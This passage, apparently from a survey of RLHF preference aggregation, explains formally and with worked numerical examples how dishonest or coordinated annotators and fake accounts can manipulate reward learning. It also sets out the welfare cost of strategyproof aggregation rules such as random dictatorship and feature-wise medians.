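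Dishonest annotators also need to coordinate, because one person has little effect on the reward model of a large group. If groups are inferred from annotators' answers, a few dozen people who all answer in the same unusual way might become a separate group with as much potential influence as the majority.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study these incentives formally. They call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can ever expect to gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof, using an example in which each annotator counts as a group:

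| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First annotator, reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If both annotators are honest, maxmin chooses response 1. If the first annotator pretends that response 1 is worthless, maxmin chooses response 2, and the liar's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same response. With the same lie, a policy that can vary its answers would give response 2 four times in seven, and the liar would get 0.64 on average, so lying still benefits the first annotator.

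They also show that one lying annotator can reduce average welfare almost to zero under the method that Zhong and colleagues propose for maximising it. In their example, one annotator slightly prefers a response that is worthless to all the others and has a feature that nobody cares about. The annotator claims to care about this feature as strongly as the method allows, so the method chooses that response. The lie works because the other annotators' preferences are much weaker than the maximum the method would accept.

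### What truthfulness costs

Making a method strategyproof can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $K$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/K$ of the best possible average welfare, which is 10% for ten annotators.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If there are at least three options and voters can rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule without randomness must either always follow one particular voter or always choose from the same two options at most. Suppose the rule follows one voter, whose favourite is worth 1 to that voter and almost nothing to the others, while another option is worth nearly 1 to everyone. The rule picks the favourite, so average welfare is about $1/K$ of what it could have been. A rule limited to two options can do even worse, because both might be nearly worthless.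 A related theorem extends the result to rules that use chance.

One strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person or group by lottery and follows their preferences. Lying about your favourite can only hurt you, because your answers matter only when the lottery picks you. If no reward is negative, picking each of $K$ people with equal probability achieves at least $1/K$ of the best possible average reward, and no strategyproof method can guarantee more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists if the model's answers can do harm, making some rewards negative.

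In the running example, following each group half the time would choose A and C equally often and give each group 0.50, compared with 0.58 under maxmin if both are honest. Securing honesty this way therefore leaves each group 0.08 worse off, because a rule that follows one group at a time never chooses the compromise, B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the $1/K$ limit by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of a response, takes the median for each feature, and trains the policy on the medians. Like the method of Zhong and colleagues, it uses pessimism to allow for errors in the estimates.

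Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating if their reports are combined by taking the median. Suppose five annotators put weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3 on politeness. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5. If the first annotator reports −100, the average drops to −19.3 and the policy becomes rude, but the median is still 0.5.

With limited data, small incentives to lie remain. If each annotator makes $n$ comparisons and responses have $d$ features, then apart from constants and logarithms the guarantees are

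$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of average welfare}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}+\kappa^*K\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The factors $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are large when the comparisons contain little information about the features that matter. Adding annotators reduces the first part of the welfare loss but increases the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

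These guarantees assume the policy can set every feature independently. For example, it would have to make answers as short and as detailed as possible at the same time. This assumption removes most of the conflict, because annotators can then settle each feature in a separate vote.

Another problem with the welfare guarantee is that its proof assumes the median of many annotators' weights approaches their average. This assumption fails in the population that motivates the sign estimator, where 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The median favours the majority's option, but the average favours the minority's.

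The median is also a poor fit for maxmin, because it ignores the 30% who care most. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't offer a strategyproof method for helping the worst-off group, and they don't test the method they do propose in experiments.

### Incentives under pooled training

Whether annotators gain by lying under pooled training depends on how sharply the policy favours the top-scoring response. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two options in proportion to the annotators' judgments. They assume that rewards are linear, that annotators always choose what they prefer, and that users ask the same questions as the annotators saw. Under these assumptions, pooled training is strategyproof, because each judgment works like a separate vote and voting against your preferred answer only makes it less common.

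An and Du note, however, that if the policy always gives the response with the highest score, the Borda count behind pooled training can reward dishonest answers. In the earlier example with five voters, Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If two of X's three supporters pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y loses two points and X wins.

Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues simulated groups that shared a favourite film and lied to promote it. On average, lying raised the probability that the system would recommend the film by 6.1 percentage points under a version of RLHF that always recommends the top film, 1.2 points under NLHF, and about 0.1 points under one version of their own rule. Their rule limits manipulation because a group's influence depends on its size. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the population, lying can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, or 60%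 for a 20% group. But the rule's choices can be less popular. People preferred the recommendation from its most proportional form to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

Pooled training also gives more influence to people who control more accounts. Someone with 1,000 fake accounts out of 100,000 supplies about 1% of the judgments if every account is equally active. Under maxmin, adding fake accounts to an existing group doesn't increase the group's weight, although their answers can distort the estimate of what the group wants. If the developer infers groups from choices, those 1,000 accounts could instead form a new group, which would get more weight the less satisfied they pretended to be. Defining groups by demographics makes this harder, but only if the developer can check what people report about themselves.
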